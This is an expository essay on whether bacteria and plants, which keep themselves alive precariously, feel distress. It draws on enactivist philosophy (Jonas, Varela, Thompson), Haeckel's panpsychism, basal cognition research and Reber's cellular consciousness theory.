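# Whether Bacteria and Plants Maintain Themselves Precariously Without Feeling Distress

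## What it means to be precarious, to have concern and to feel distress

Bacteria and plants stay alive only through constant activity, and they respond to many of the things that could kill them. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether any of this activity involves feeling. Some think every living thing feels, some think feeling requires a nervous system, and others think an organism can have a stake in its own survival without feeling anything about it. Much of the disagreement depends on what a few terms mean, and the examples of a starving bacterium and a leaf that a caterpillar is eating help clarify them.

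The bacterium is a single cell in water whose sugar is running out. *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, by the philosopher Evan Thompson (2022), describes how many bacteria alternate between swimming in a straight line and tumbling at random. A cell keeps its heading while the nutrient concentration rises. When it falls, the cell tumbles until it happens on a direction in which the concentration rises again. If the cell never finds one, its reactions slow for lack of fuel, it can no longer repair its membrane, and eventually it disintegrates.

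It is harder to say what is at stake for a plant under attack than for a bacterium, because a plant can survive losing many leaves, though the cells being eaten die. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) describe the response to attack in *Cell consciousness*. The plant can release volatile compounds that set off defence responses in neighbouring plants. It also makes more of certain toxins, while other, stored toxins escape from cells that a caterpillar breaks open. Cell walls, and plugs of a carbohydrate called callose in the channels between cells, keep the toxins away from the living tissue next to the wound. Robinson and colleagues think the plant feels none of this, but other biologists conclude from much the same facts that plants feel.

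### What keeps a cell going

Much of the vocabulary for describing these threats comes from the enactive approach, a school in the philosophy of mind to which Thompson belongs. Enactivists hold that explaining mind requires the same concepts as explaining life. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for a network of processes that makes its own components and its own boundary. In a cell, the standard example, reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting substances together and controls what enters and leaves. Without the membrane, the reactions would stop. Maturana and Varela's definition requires the network to keep regenerating the processes and relations that produce it, and to mark itself off from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

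A cell continually replaces its molecules and remains the same cell as long as the pattern of mutual production holds. Although Tibor Gánti's rival theory of minimal life includes reproduction, Maturana and Varela's definition does not mention it. By this definition, a cell that could never divide would still be alive, so the starving bacterium's own continuation is at stake, not that of its line.

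A system is precarious if its processes would run down without the network they form to sustain them, even if outside conditions stayed the same. Conditions must stay the same because anything will fall apart if heated enough. A membrane removed from a cell degrades, even in the same fluid at the same temperature, because nothing rebuilds it. Without the membrane, the cell's reactions run down as their ingredients drift apart. Precariousness is permanent, so a bacterium in rich broth is as precarious as a starving one, though it is in much less danger.

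Autonomy is the same pattern, but the processes need not be chemical. In enactive theory, an autonomous system is a precarious network in which every process enables at least one other process in the network and depends on at least one other. A cell qualifies, and Thompson names the immune system and insect colonies as other candidates.

Every cell tolerates only a certain range of temperature, acidity, salt and food supply. The limit of that range is its viability boundary, beyond which the network cannot hold together and the cell disintegrates. Adaptivity is the ability to register movement towards or away from this boundary and to act before crossing it, either by moving elsewhere or by changing the conditions. Registering this movement only requires that the cell's internal state differ according to whether conditions are getting better or worse, and that its behaviour differ accordingly.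 The swimming bacterium meets this description because it tumbles when the sugar level falls, while it still has fuel to swim.

Thompson takes adaptivity from the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo. He needs it because autopoiesis, which Maturana and Varela had thought sufficient for life, turned out to be too weak a criterion on its own. Some artificial systems, simulated or chemical, consist of little more than a membrane that catalyses its own formation. They count as autopoietic because they produce themselves and separate themselves from their surroundings, but they have no internal metabolism and do not act on their surroundings in a directed way. Thompson treats them as vesicles or proto-cells and reserves life for systems that are both autopoietic and adaptive.

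Sense-making is a system's response to its surroundings as better or worse for its own continuation. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to a cell that can use it. Concern is an organism's directedness towards its own continued existence. The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, and on Thompson's reading it is "a form of existence or mode of being, not a mental state". The word can therefore mislead newcomers, because an organism with concern in this sense may or may not feel anything, although a concerned person ordinarily does. Enactivists argue that a precarious cell has concern, and their argument needs separate discussion.

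### Why a rock or a candle flame falls short

A rock is not precarious, even though a hammer can destroy it. It lasts because its bonds are strong. It does not have to do anything to go on existing, and no network of processes sustains it.

A candle flame is precarious, and depending on how finely one divides the steps of its burning, it may even pass for autonomous. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, the heat vaporises it, and the vapour burns and gives off more heat. If one step stops, the others fail within moments, even if the room and its temperature stay the same. But the burning uses up the wax, wick and oxygen without making any of them. The edge of a flame is only the place where burning stops, whereas a membrane is a structure that the cell builds and then relies on. A flame also does nothing to keep itself from going out. It shrinks as the wax runs short and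 bends in a draught, but neither change offsets the threat the way a bacterium's tumbling offsets a fall in sugar.

Precariousness by itself is common. A candle flame is precarious, but few people think it feels distress when it goes out. When philosophers ask whether precarious things feel, they are asking about organisms, which are also autopoietic and adaptive.

### Damage, need, evaluation and distress

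Words such as "suffering", "harm" and "stress" conflate several things that must be distinguished for the question about feeling to make sense.

Damage is the breaking of structure or function, as when the caterpillar cuts through the leaf. Need is the lack of something an organism requires to continue. The bacterium needs sugar whether or not it can swim towards any. Even the self-making vesicles have needs in a minimal sense, since their production stops when the raw material runs out, although they respond to nothing. Evaluation is responding differently to what helps and what harms the organism, and the term does not imply that the organism feels anything. The bacterium evaluates when it tumbles in one condition and swims on in the other. Felt distress is an experience that feels unpleasant, or in technical terms has negative hedonic valence.

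Damage and need can occur without distress. The philosopher Paul Carus, who edited the journal The Monist, argued this about damage in *Panpsychism and Panbiotism* (1893). He was opposing the view, which he found in Kant and the psychologist Alexander Bain, that pain accompanies whatever hinders life and pleasure whatever furthers it. He pointed out that a growing tooth usually hurts as much as a decaying one, and that a drug that kills the nerve relieves the pain but hastens the decay. These examples show that pain does not rise and fall with damage in a creature that certainly feels. They don't show whether a leaf feels, because they come from human beings, who have pains to compare with their injuries.

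Plant scientists constantly use the word "stress", which can be confused with distress. Robinson and colleagues, who deny that plants feel anything, name "abiotic stress" (such as drought or cold) as one trigger for a plant's defence compounds. In that usage, a stressed plant is one under adverse conditions that disturb its functioning, and a stress response is whatever the plant does about them, so neither term implies that the plant feels distress.

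Whether evaluation can occur without distress is much harder to settle. Nobody disputes that a bacterium evaluates in the sense just given, but people disagree about whether a drop in sugar levels is also unpleasant for it.

### Irritability and sentience

Thompson marks the same division with two older words, irritability and sentience. Irritability, in the physiologist's sense, is the ability to receive a stimulus and respond to it. Sentience is the capacity to feel, and Thompson holds that a feeling is partly defined by its hedonic valence, which may be pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. The two words were not always distinguished. In an 1883 textbook, the physiologist Michael Foster wrote of a stimulus acting on a "sentient surface", meaning only a surface that responds. Readers who assume the modern meaning can therefore mistake older claims about response for claims about feeling.

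Some writers have inferred feeling from irritability. Haeckel (1900), in *The Riddle of the Universe*, recalled that people had once granted souls to animals but not to plants, until a comparison of the irritability and movements of higher plants and lower animals convinced many observers that both must have souls. This inference fails under Thompson's distinction, because a plant and a simple animal may be equally irritable whether both feel, only one does, or neither does.

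Robinson and colleagues define sentience similarly but a little more broadly, as experiencing what one senses together with experiencing affects such as emotions and moods. An imaginary creature that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything could be sentient on one definition and not the other. Distress requires sentience on either definition, because it is an affect and has a valence. Sentience is a capacity, so a sentient organism need not be in distress at any given moment.

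### Haeckel's three positions

The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel named the positions in this debate in his 1892 essay "Our Monism". As Thompson quotes him, one can conceive of feeling as "a universal world-principle", "a vital activity of all organisms" or "the particular mental activity of man". Panpsychism is the view that all matter feels, and biopsychism is the view that all living things do. Haeckel called the third position zoopsychism, by which he meant that real "soul-life", in which feeling and will have become separate, belongs only to the higher animals and is most fully developed in human beings.

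Thompson uses Haeckel's term "zoopsychism" differently, for the position that animals are the only sentient organisms. His zoopsychist could include a worm that Haeckel's would exclude, because the criterion is now the bare capacity to feel rather than a developed soul-life. Thompson's sense is more useful for a question about bacteria and plants, and it leaves zoopsychists free to disagree about whether all animals feel or only some.

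Thompson also narrows biopsychism. Contrasted with panpsychism, the term suggests that all organisms are sentient and that nothing else is. He evaluates only the first claim, because defending the second would mean taking a position on robots and other artificial systems.

Haeckel was, by his own account, a literal panpsychist. He held that sulphur and quicksilver could form cinnabar when rubbed together only if their molecules "mutually feel each other" and move together by attraction. Carus replied that although sentient beings seek pleasure and avoid pain, it does not follow that everything that seeks and avoids feels pleasure and pain. He was writing about atoms, and he thought that pleasure and pain could arise only in an organised system of feelings. His logical point also applies to a swimming bacterium, though a biopsychist can fairly answer that a cell with a viability boundary is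 a better candidate for feeling than a grain of sulphur.

It is also unclear how much Haeckel meant by feeling. In 1892 he explained it as pleasure and pain. Yet in *The Riddle of the Universe*, in a passage on *Psychic Gradations*, he held that the will of the lower animals remains unconscious and that consciousness arises only in the higher ones. If he meant both, then he credited atoms with a kind of pleasure that involves no consciousness. That is not what Thompson means by sentience, and it may not be a coherent idea.

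### The test

If precariousness is enough for distress, then every precarious organism feels distress, including any bacterium or plant that is precarious. A single precarious organism that feels nothing would refute the claim.

The claim is more sensible if it means that being precarious is enough for an organism to feel distress when its continuation is under threat. A starving bacterium would then feel something unpleasant as the sugar falls, and so would a plant, or at least the cells of its leaf, as a caterpillar feeds. Without the condition that there is a threat, the claim would imply that every organism is in distress for its whole life, even a bacterium with all the sugar it can use, because organisms are always precarious.

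Even on this reading, the claim is stronger than biopsychism, which says only that all organisms can feel, not what they feel or when. It is also stronger than Thompson's position. He accepts that living things are precarious and make sense of their surroundings, but finds the case for their sentience inconclusive. Precariousness might instead be necessary for distress but not sufficient. A bacterium that felt nothing would refute the claim that precariousness is sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary. Bacteria and plants are the natural test cases because they are precarious by any account and have no nervous system.

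## The enactivist case that staying alive is already a kind of concern

Precariousness alone cannot give a thing a stake in its own survival, because a candle flame is precarious and has no such stake. Enactivists need a further reason for saying that a starving bacterium has one, and they take most of it from Hans Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas started from human beings, who know first-hand what it is to strive and to care whether they go on living, and worked back to the simplest organisms. Di Paolo, in his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, welcomed a new edition because cognitive science was only then beginning to take value and emotion seriously, and Jonas had already traced both to the activity of organisms.

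### Metabolism as need

Jonas's argument starts from the fact that a bacterium, unlike a rock, continues to exist by replacing its atoms through metabolism. The cell is therefore never identical to the particles inside it. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, translate Jonas's remark that an organism that ever coincided with the sum of its matter would have "ceased to live".

Jonas saw both freedom and need in this relation to matter, neither of which a rock has. The organism is free of any particular particles, because others will do as well. But it always needs some particles, so it depends on surroundings that may fail to provide them.

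Jonas argued that an organism exists only through what it does. If it stops taking in matter and rebuilding itself, it soon stops being an organism, so its survival is always uncertain and depends partly on its own activity. He concluded from this dependence that an organism has an "absolute interest" in its own being, and that value came into an otherwise indifferent universe with mortal things. Weber and Varela give his German word for this condition, *Sorge* (care or concern), and explain it as the need to avoid perishing.

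A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter streams through it, and depends on a supply that may run out, so the flow of matter alone cannot show that staying alive is a kind of concern. Jonas also required that an organism's existence be its "own achievement", and a flame fails this condition because it makes none of what it burns. The argument therefore depends on self-production, which is why Weber and Varela could so easily join it to the theory of autopoiesis.

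Jonas was also concerned with what endures in an organism, which is a particular form of activity, rather than with how long it endures. Rocks outlast bacteria, and he remarked that if permanence were what mattered, life should never have started.

Concern in this sense is a mode of being, so we should not expect to find a part of the cell that holds it or a separate event that expresses it. A patient, by contrast, can lose the wish to live, and later recover it, while the body goes on digesting and healing. A bacterium cannot lose its concern and stay alive, because its concern consists in keeping itself going.

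The argument is fairly strong up to this point. A cell continues to exist as a cell only through its own activity, so something is at stake for it in a way that nothing is for a rock. It is harder to show that survival matters to the organism, if "matters to it" means more than that its activity tends towards survival.

Jonas thought it did mean more. He wrote of a subjective point of view and inwardness, and drew on Darwin for support. If humans descend from simpler organisms, he argued, they can either deny their own strivings and enjoyments, which they experience first-hand, or grant other organisms some share in them. Di Paolo adds that much of this inwardness may be only nascent in simpler organisms.

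Because humans evolved gradually from simpler organisms, human feeling probably had simpler forerunners, but this doesn't show how far back they go. Vertebrates also evolved gradually from organisms without backbones, so gradual descent doesn't imply that the earliest organisms had a faint form of every later trait. As Thompson reads him, Jonas suggests that value and sentience extend to exactly the same organisms, but never explains why being directed towards something should involve feeling anything about it.

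### Plants and the distance that animals cross

Jonas credited plants as well as animals with concern for their own being, but he thought plants lacked distance from what they need. A plant is in direct contact with soil, air and light, so it can meet its needs without travelling. An animal has to go and find its food, and often has to escape predators.

On Di Paolo's reading, movement opens a gap in space and a gap in time between need and satisfaction. Animals need perception and action to cross the gap in space, because they must sense and reach things they are not yet touching. They also need emotion to keep going while the need is unmet. During that time, need becomes appetite, desire and fear of danger, and satisfaction becomes satiation and relief. Metabolism makes this possible by storing energy that the animal can use to move. Jonas doubted that movement was a gain, since the extra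 freedom it gives animals comes with extra precariousness.

On this scheme, the plant has a concern, and the caterpillar eating its leaf works against it. If fear requires an interval before the danger arrives, the plant does not fear the caterpillar. But fear is only one kind of felt distress, and Jonas's contrast separates plants from animals mainly by what they could anticipate. An animal's pain from a wound it already has does not obviously require such an interval, so someone who accepts Jonas's account of desire and fear can still ask whether the cells at the edge of the bite feel anything.

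The swimming bacterium fits the scheme badly. It uses stored energy to move toward higher concentrations of sugar, so by the test of movement it is closer to an animal than an oak is. But it samples only the water it is in, and does not perceive sugar at a distance and then set out for it. Someone who wanted to reserve desire for animals could say that the bacterium moves without having a goal it has not yet reached. Jonas's distinction, at least in Di Paolo's account, marks the passage to animal life and does not settle the case of a motile single cell.

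### Varela's changing statements

Before Francisco Varela took up Jonas's view, he and Humberto Maturana held in their early writings on autopoiesis that living systems are cognitive systems, without mentioning sentience. Maturana's reasoning, which Thompson quotes at length, starts from the circular organisation of the cell. Each internal state needs certain interactions with the surroundings for the next state to follow, and the cycle returns the cell to the states it started from. The organisation therefore amounts to a prediction that interactions of the same class will happen again, and if the prediction fails, the cell disintegrates. Maturana defined cognition as acting in ways that are relevant to the system's own maintenance. On this definition, a nervous system only enlarges a capacity that the cell already has.

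This is a claim about what cells do, and at this stage Maturana and Varela held that value came from the observer. A biologist might call sugar good for the bacterium, but in their view that goodness was part of the biologist's description.

In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, published in 1992, Varela said that bacteria and amoebae avoid some things and seek others, much as cats and people do, and that he had no grounds for calling it a different kind of behaviour. He said an amoeba distinguishes between what it likes and does not like, and "in that sense, there is sentience". But he said there was "no consciousness of pain or pleasure".

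Whether those two remarks fit together depends on what Varela meant by consciousness. Thompson, who worked with him, thinks he meant the ability to be aware of a feeling as one's own, which would leave open whether the amoeba has feelings without being aware of them in that way. Thompson adds that in these dialogues Varela often tried to present the orthodox scientific view, and flagged when he was giving his own, which he thought heterodox. The 1987 remarks are therefore weak evidence of what Varela believed about pleasure and pain in single cells, but they clearly show that he was willing to use the word "sentience" for a pattern of approach and avoidance.

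Over the next decade Varela came to speak of living as sense-making. His last statement of this view, *Life after Kant*, written with the biologist and philosopher Andreas Weber, appeared after his death in 2001. It begins with Immanuel Kant's problem of whether organisms really have purposes. Kant called an organism a natural purpose, a thing that is both cause and effect of itself, because each part exists through the others and for their sake. But he thought that human beings can only judge organisms to be purposive, and cannot know whether they really are. Many modern biologists go further and treat talk of purpose as shorthand for the results of natural selection.

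Weber and Varela reject both positions. They hold that purpose and value belong to the organism itself rather than to the biologist's description of it. The organism's basic purpose is to maintain its own identity. A second purpose follows from this, because an organism that must maintain itself evaluates its surroundings by how they affect its ability to do so. The physical environment then becomes a world in which things have meaning for the organism.

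It is much less clear whether they also attribute feeling to all living things. Some of their language suggests that they do. They write that an individual that produces itself is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency", and that life is always subjective "in the strong sense of the word". Elsewhere they use the same terms in a weaker sense. They define subjectivity as the absolute interest that an organism takes in its continued existence, which is what Jonas calls concern. They explain the valence that stimuli acquire as attraction or rejection, approach or escape, and a bacterium that feels nothing could show all of these.

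The paper can be read thinly, as a theory of evaluation, or thickly, as a claim that every cell has experiences. Much of the theory of evaluation is persuasive, but the paper gives no separate argument for the second claim. Thompson notes that Weber and Varela never explicitly mention sentience in their case for the simplest organisms, though they seem to accept Jonas's view that even these organisms strive and feel. He thinks that they, like Jonas, don't explain why being purposive should also mean having experiences.

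The paper also raises a problem about plants that is separate from the question of feeling. Weber and Varela apply autopoiesis strictly to the cell. They deny that a multicellular organism is itself a second-order autopoietic unit, and say that it inherits its autonomy and its sense-making "through the configuration of its neural identity". Plants have no neurons, so the account, taken literally, attributes concern to each cell in the leaf but does not explain how the whole plant comes to have any. They probably did not mean to leave plants out, since elsewhere they extend their conclusions to multicellular organisms in general. Still, an enactivist who wants to say that the plant has a stake in what the caterpillar does needs another account of what unifies the plant.

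### Why self-production alone gives no better or worse

Weber and Varela argue that things can be better or worse for a cell simply because it produces itself. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone cannot establish this, and his correction is now a standard part of enactive theory.

A system is autopoietic if it is a network that regenerates itself and its boundary. Autopoiesis in this sense does not come in degrees. A bacterium with enough sugar for a week and one with enough for a minute satisfy the definition equally well, so nothing in it makes the drift towards starvation a change for the worse. A dead cell no longer meets the definition, but by then no cell is left for the difference to matter to.

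Adaptivity supplies the missing scale by making value a matter of degree, since a cell can be nearer to its viability boundary or further from it. It also places the ranking in the organism. An observer with the right instruments could rank any cell's situations by how close they bring it to disintegrating, but an adaptive cell's own internal states and behaviour also vary with that ranking.

Thompson argues that Maturana and Varela's older claim that every autopoietic system is cognitive holds only if autopoiesis includes adaptivity. He also disagrees with Maturana's picture of a cell that keeps returning to the same states, because both organisms and their surroundings change in ways that need not repeat. A living system has to regulate itself under conditions it has never met. Di Paolo found this need implicit in Jonas, who pictured the organism riding the changes of its matter "like a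 crest of a wave".

Once sense-making requires adaptivity, a cell can be concerned with staying alive without making sense of every threat to its life. A bacterium might drift into a toxin for which it has no receptor. The cell is precarious, and by Jonas's account it has an interest in continuing, so the toxin is bad for it. But until the toxin disturbs something that the cell does register, the cell does nothing differently, and the toxin has no meaning for it. The cell has a need and soon has damage, but it evaluates neither. Anyone who holds that threats feel unpleasant to bacteria presumably means threats that they register, so even on that view the cell could at first feel nothing of the toxin.

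### Thompson's argument from autonomy to sentience

Once an enactivist has autonomy, adaptivity and sense-making, it is natural to ask whether they add up to feeling. Thompson sets out the argument that he thinks an enactive biopsychist would give. In slightly plainer words, its steps are these:

1. A system that is autonomous and adaptive makes sense of its surroundings, responding differently to events that have positive and negative value for it.
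2. A system that is autopoietic and adaptive is a living individual, and it is the simplest molecular case of an autonomous, adaptive sense-maker.
3. Sense-making implies motivation, which arises from feeling attracted and repelled, and affect, the positive and negative valences that go with it.
4. Sense-making therefore requires motivation and affect.
5. Anything that is autopoietic and adaptive, and anything autonomous and adaptive more generally, therefore has motivation and affect, and so is sentient.

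The opening claim is nearly true by definition, because adaptivity already includes registering better and worse and acting accordingly, and sense-making means little more than that. Someone could still object to the word "value" and say, as Maturana and Varela once did, that only an observer finds anything good or bad for a cell. Thompson treats the claim as a working principle of the enactive approach and does not argue for it again here, so a critic who rejects it is rejecting enactivism as a whole.

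A follower of Tibor Gánti would dispute the claim about life, saying that life also requires reproduction and heredity. This objection does little to weaken the argument, because bacteria reproduce and so would still count as alive, and because the argument bases sense-making on adaptive autonomy, whatever else life may require.

The last two steps follow logically from the earlier ones. If sense-making implies affect, then nothing can make sense of its surroundings without affect, so adaptive organisms have affect too. This conclusion may be too broad, since it applies to every adaptive autonomous system, including any immune system or insect colony that qualifies. Thompson infers that if all life is sentient, some principle beyond autonomy and sense-making must explain why.

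The argument depends on the claim that sense-making implies motivation and affect, which Thompson himself singles out as the problematic one. Words such as "attracted" and "repelled" make this claim seem more plausible because they can describe either behaviour or feeling. If attraction means only that the bacterium tends to end up where the sugar is, then sense-making implies attraction but not sentience. Sentience does follow if attraction means that the sugar feels inviting, but then the claim needs support beyond the behaviour itself.

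Sense-making does not appear to entail feeling in the way that being square entails having corners. A person can say, without apparent contradiction, that a bacterium registers the falling sugar, tumbles, finds a better heading and feels nothing throughout. That description may be false, but if it is, that would be a discovery about bacteria and would not follow from the meaning of "sense-making".

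The other kind of support would be an abductive argument that some of what bacteria do makes better sense if they feel than if they do not. Thompson's difficulty is that the enactive theory already seems to explain sense-making by self-production and adaptivity. The more completely an enactivist explains the cell's behaviour in terms of its viability, the less remains for feeling to explain.

The claim is probably still attractive because of human experience. People feel drawn to what they pursue and put off by what they avoid, and things that feel good or bad to a creature certainly have significance for it. Thompson grants that sentience seems to be enough for sense-making in this way. But the argument depends on the converse, that there is no sense-making without sentience, and the human case cannot establish this because humans have both.

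He does leave the biopsychist one more option, which is to assume that sense-making involves feeling and see where that leads. He says that if the assumption produced new models and experiments that improved the understanding of life and sentience, those results would count as an argument in its favour. This is a reasonable way to treat a scientific hypothesis. It also means that the assumption must be justified by its results, and that enactivists need not accept it beforehand.

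### Where enactivists stop

Some enactivists accept the argument up to sense-making but don't extend it to sentience. Thompson took this position in *Mind in Life* (2007), where he tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems. He gave three reasons, none of which he now finds compelling.

He had argued, following the philosopher Susan Hurley, that a creature cannot have a felt awareness of something unless it can also form intentions about it. He now thinks this conflates having a feeling with recognising the feeling as a state of oneself. He had also doubted that a single cell could have the basic self-awareness that phenomenologists find in all experience, since that seemed to require a nervous system that loops back on the body's own processes. He now thinks he overlooked the possibility that a cell that moves itself might sense its own movement as distinct from its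 surroundings. He had worried, too, that attributing consciousness to cells would make it hard to understand the unconscious processes that keep a human body going. He now replies that he had neglected the difference between a cell living on its own and a cell that is part of a larger organism.

Thompson took back these reasons without becoming a biopsychist. He thinks the enactive theory does not decide the matter. Xabier Barandiaran, another enactivist, ties cognition itself to the coordination of sensing and movement through a nervous system, and Thompson supposes that he would say the same of sentience. Others would reserve the term "sense-making" for sentient animals. Every sense-maker would then be sentient, and a bacterium would be adaptive and precarious without making sense of anything.

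The discussion of valence in *Life after Kant* may also lead enactivists to hold that all sense-making is affective. If "affective" means that an organism is never indifferent to its surroundings, the claim is true of any bacterium that swims towards sugar, and it restates the idea of concern. The claim becomes controversial only if it means that the organism feels this lack of indifference. An enactivist who calls bacteria affective may therefore disagree with Thompson about sentience, or may agree with him and use the word more broadly.

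### Knowing life by living

Enactivists also have an argument from Jonas that does not rely on sense-making and affect. Jonas held that only life can know life, and Thompson took up this principle in *Mind in Life* as a transcendental argument. Kant used such arguments to work out what must be true of us for something to appear to us as it does. Thompson asks what it takes for anyone to recognise a living thing as living.

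Jonas imagined a God who knew only the laws of mathematical physics and chemistry. Thompson explains that such a God could presumably follow every molecule in a bacterium but would not recognise it as a living thing, because those laws contain nothing about individuals that keep themselves going for a purpose. Seeing a bacterium as alive requires seeing it as a self-producing unity for which things matter. Human beings can do this because they are such unities and know what it is like. Their knowledge includes feeling, both the pleasantness and unpleasantness of things and a more general feeling of being alive that rises and falls with what happens to them. On this argument, we are warranted in extending feeling to everything we understand as living, because nobody can understand life without drawing on that experience.

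Weber and Varela rely on the same idea when they answer Kant, who held that human beings cannot see directly into the purposes of organisms. They reply that human beings are organisms, and so have intuitive access to organic life that no outside observer could have. When we watch bacteria swim away from a harmful chemical, we understand what they are doing from our own case.

The obvious criticism is that Jonas projects human inwardness onto things that may have none. *Encounter and Otherness*, a critical study of his interpretation of metabolism, finds this criticism partly misguided but useful for exposing an ambiguity about what part actual meetings with other organisms play in his argument. According to the study, *The Phenomenon of Life* lacks an account of such meetings. Jonas's earlier manuscript *Organism and Freedom* fills some of the gaps, but the study still has to borrow a point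 from another philosopher to justify his approach. The difficulty is serious because, if our idea of an organism's inwardness came entirely from our own experience, nothing we learned from a particular bacterium could ever correct it.

The conclusion also goes further than the argument can support. Suppose Jonas is right that only a feeling creature could recognise a bacterium as alive. It does not follow that the bacterium feels, just as a melody need not hear because only creatures that hear can recognise it. A defender may answer that life differs from melodies because our idea of being alive takes its content from our own felt life, and without feeling it would no longer be an idea of life. That answer is hard to reconcile with how people use the idea. They recognise mosses and yeasts as alive without hesitation, and many are sure that mosses and yeasts feel nothing. *Mind in Life* itself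 combined Jonas's principle with a tentative restriction of sentience to animals, so Thompson did not then think the two were incompatible.

Thompson acknowledges that the argument is open only to those who accept the phenomenological critique of scientific naturalism, and that it concerns how life becomes intelligible to us before any science begins. It does not address biologists' questions, such as whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement, or whether what it senses is pleasant or unpleasant to it. Two people could accept every step and still disagree about whether a bacterium feels anything as its sugar runs out, and they could not use the argument to settle it.

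## The case that cells and plants feel

Some biologists and psychologists consider whether a starving bacterium feels by looking at what cells do and what they are made of, and set aside how humans come to recognise a living thing. Researchers in basal cognition mostly say that every organism evaluates, and leave open whether it feels. The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant cell biologist František Baluška and their colleagues make the stronger claim that every cell feels. Several plant scientists and philosophers also argue that plants feel, and their case could succeed even if bacteria felt nothing.

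### Valence as a biological function

Basal cognition is sensing, memory and decision-like behaviour in organisms without nervous systems. The term also refers to the research programme that studies it. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of work on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, gives a common reason for the programme. Organisms without brains live in the same changeable and dangerous world as animals and have as much to gain from detecting and remembering things about it, so it is strange to reserve the word "cognition" for the minority of organisms that have neurons.

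Pamela Lyon calls her approach "biogenic". *The brain is not mental!* explains that a biogenic account starts from the facts of biology and works up to human beings, while an anthropogenic one takes human cognition as its model and works down. In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon borrows a definition of cognition from comparative psychology, the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information, and extends it to microbes. A bacterium that compares the current sugar level with the level a moment ago fits this definition, which does not mention feeling.

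Lyon and Kuchling (2021), in *Valuing what happens*, apply the same approach to valence. Psychologists often describe core affect, the raw material of emotion, in terms of valence (how good or bad a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Lyon and Kuchling think nobody can currently say what valence is or where in nature it occurs. Emotion researchers argue over mammals and a few celebrated invertebrates such as bees and fruit flies, rarely consider simpler animals, and leave out organisms without neurons.

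Lyon and Kuchling argue that valence must be very widespread, because an organism that could not tell advantage from harm would soon die. A stimulus has valence in this sense if it is attractive, acceptable or barely tolerable to the organism, as the organism's behaviour and physiology reveal. A biologist could study this kind of evaluation by measuring how a cell weighs a rising toxin against a rising sugar. Lyon and Kuchling offer a framework for investigating valence in any organism, so it should apply to slime moulds and plants as well as bacteria, and they sketch how a computational model might begin.

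Lyon and Kuchling are more cautious about affect than about valence. The subtitle of *Valuing what happens* describes an approach to valence "and (potentially) affect". They note that the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traced affect back to the way single cells keep their internal conditions within tolerable limits, but also that scientists don't yet agree on whether animals with brains experience emotions. Even a firm claim that bacteria have affect would not establish that they feel, since some writers also define affect without requiring feeling. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, for example, uses "affect" for valenced states that influence motivation, learning and action, whether or not the animal consciously feels them.

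Other writers define valence so that it requires feeling. According to *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch takes valence to be something like a command within an experience to get more or less of that experience. A reader who uses the word as Birch does and reads that bacteria have valence will conclude that bacteria have experiences, which Lyon and Kuchling have not claimed.

"Sentience" can mislead in the same way. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, grants some degree of sentience to all living things, and "minimal sentience" to bacteria because they swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. Yet when she compares forms of life, she says that neither bacteria nor plants have subjective experience, which she thinks typically requires a nervous system. On Thompson's definition, her bacteria are not sentient. Her own definition is not quite consistent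 with denying them subjective experience, since it describes the valenced responses of sentient organisms as meaningful experiences.

### The Cellular Basis of Consciousness

Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) hold in *The CBC theory and its entailments* that all living organisms, and only living organisms, are conscious and self-aware and have valenced experiences. They call the theory the Cellular Basis of Consciousness. It is full biopsychism, including the claim that only living things are conscious, which Thompson declined to assess. If they are right, the bacterium that tumbles as the sugar runs out probably finds the change unpleasant.

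The main argument that cells and plants feel is that flexible behaviour needs feeling. In *Sentient plants?*, Reber (2018) describes a swimming cell that faces changing nutrients and temperatures and may meet toxins or predators. To choose a direction, it must compare the current temperature with its memory of the temperature a little way back, and when the available sugar changes, it must switch on different genes. Reber thinks that a cell without a subjective awareness of these changes would be "a Darwinian dead-end". He supports this with experiments on learning and memory in single cells.

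Reber doesn't show that a cell would need feeling to do the tasks on his list, which all consist of detecting, storing, comparing and responding. The enactive argument has the same gap. Thompson objects that Reber merely postulates that sensing is the same as feeling. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who treat an open-ended capacity for learning as the marker of consciousness, raise much the same objection.

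Human bodies also seem to supply counterexamples. Pancreatic cells detect a rise in blood sugar and release insulin, and the person feels nothing. Reber could answer that the cells feel it even though the person doesn't. That answer is consistent with his theory, but it shows how hard it would be to find any regulation that he would have to count as unfelt.

The objection is more serious because the theory's defenders, Reber and colleagues, treat "sentience", "consciousness", "cognition" and similar terms as loose synonyms, and regard this as an advantage. When Damasio grants that bacteria do remarkable things but denies that they are truly conscious, Reber and colleagues reply that the disagreement is about labels, not science. If so, "bacteria are conscious" means only that bacteria sense, remember and respond, which Damasio already accepts. If it means more than that, the claim needs evidence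 beyond the behaviour he accepts.

Reber accepts that the burden of proof falls on those who credit single cells with sentience, but he says critics must also give a principled reason why experience requires a nervous system. This is a fair demand of anyone who says flatly that bacteria feel nothing. If critics cannot meet it, they have not ruled out feeling in bacteria, but that does not show that bacteria feel.

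Reber and his colleagues also argue that their theory gives a simpler account of evolution. The philosopher Daniel Dennett credits bacteria with "competence without comprehension", meaning that they do clever things without understanding or experiencing any of it. Reber and his colleagues reply that learning, perception, colony-building and other abilities would then each have had to arise through separate genetic changes. They think it far more likely that the first cells were sentient and that these abilities came with sentience.

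Sentience would simplify a cell's evolution less than it seems to. A sentient cell would still need a receptor to detect sugar and some molecular change to store a memory of it, and feeling hungry would not produce either one. Unfelt abilities also don't have to evolve from nothing each time, because a cell can use the same receptors and internal signals for several purposes.

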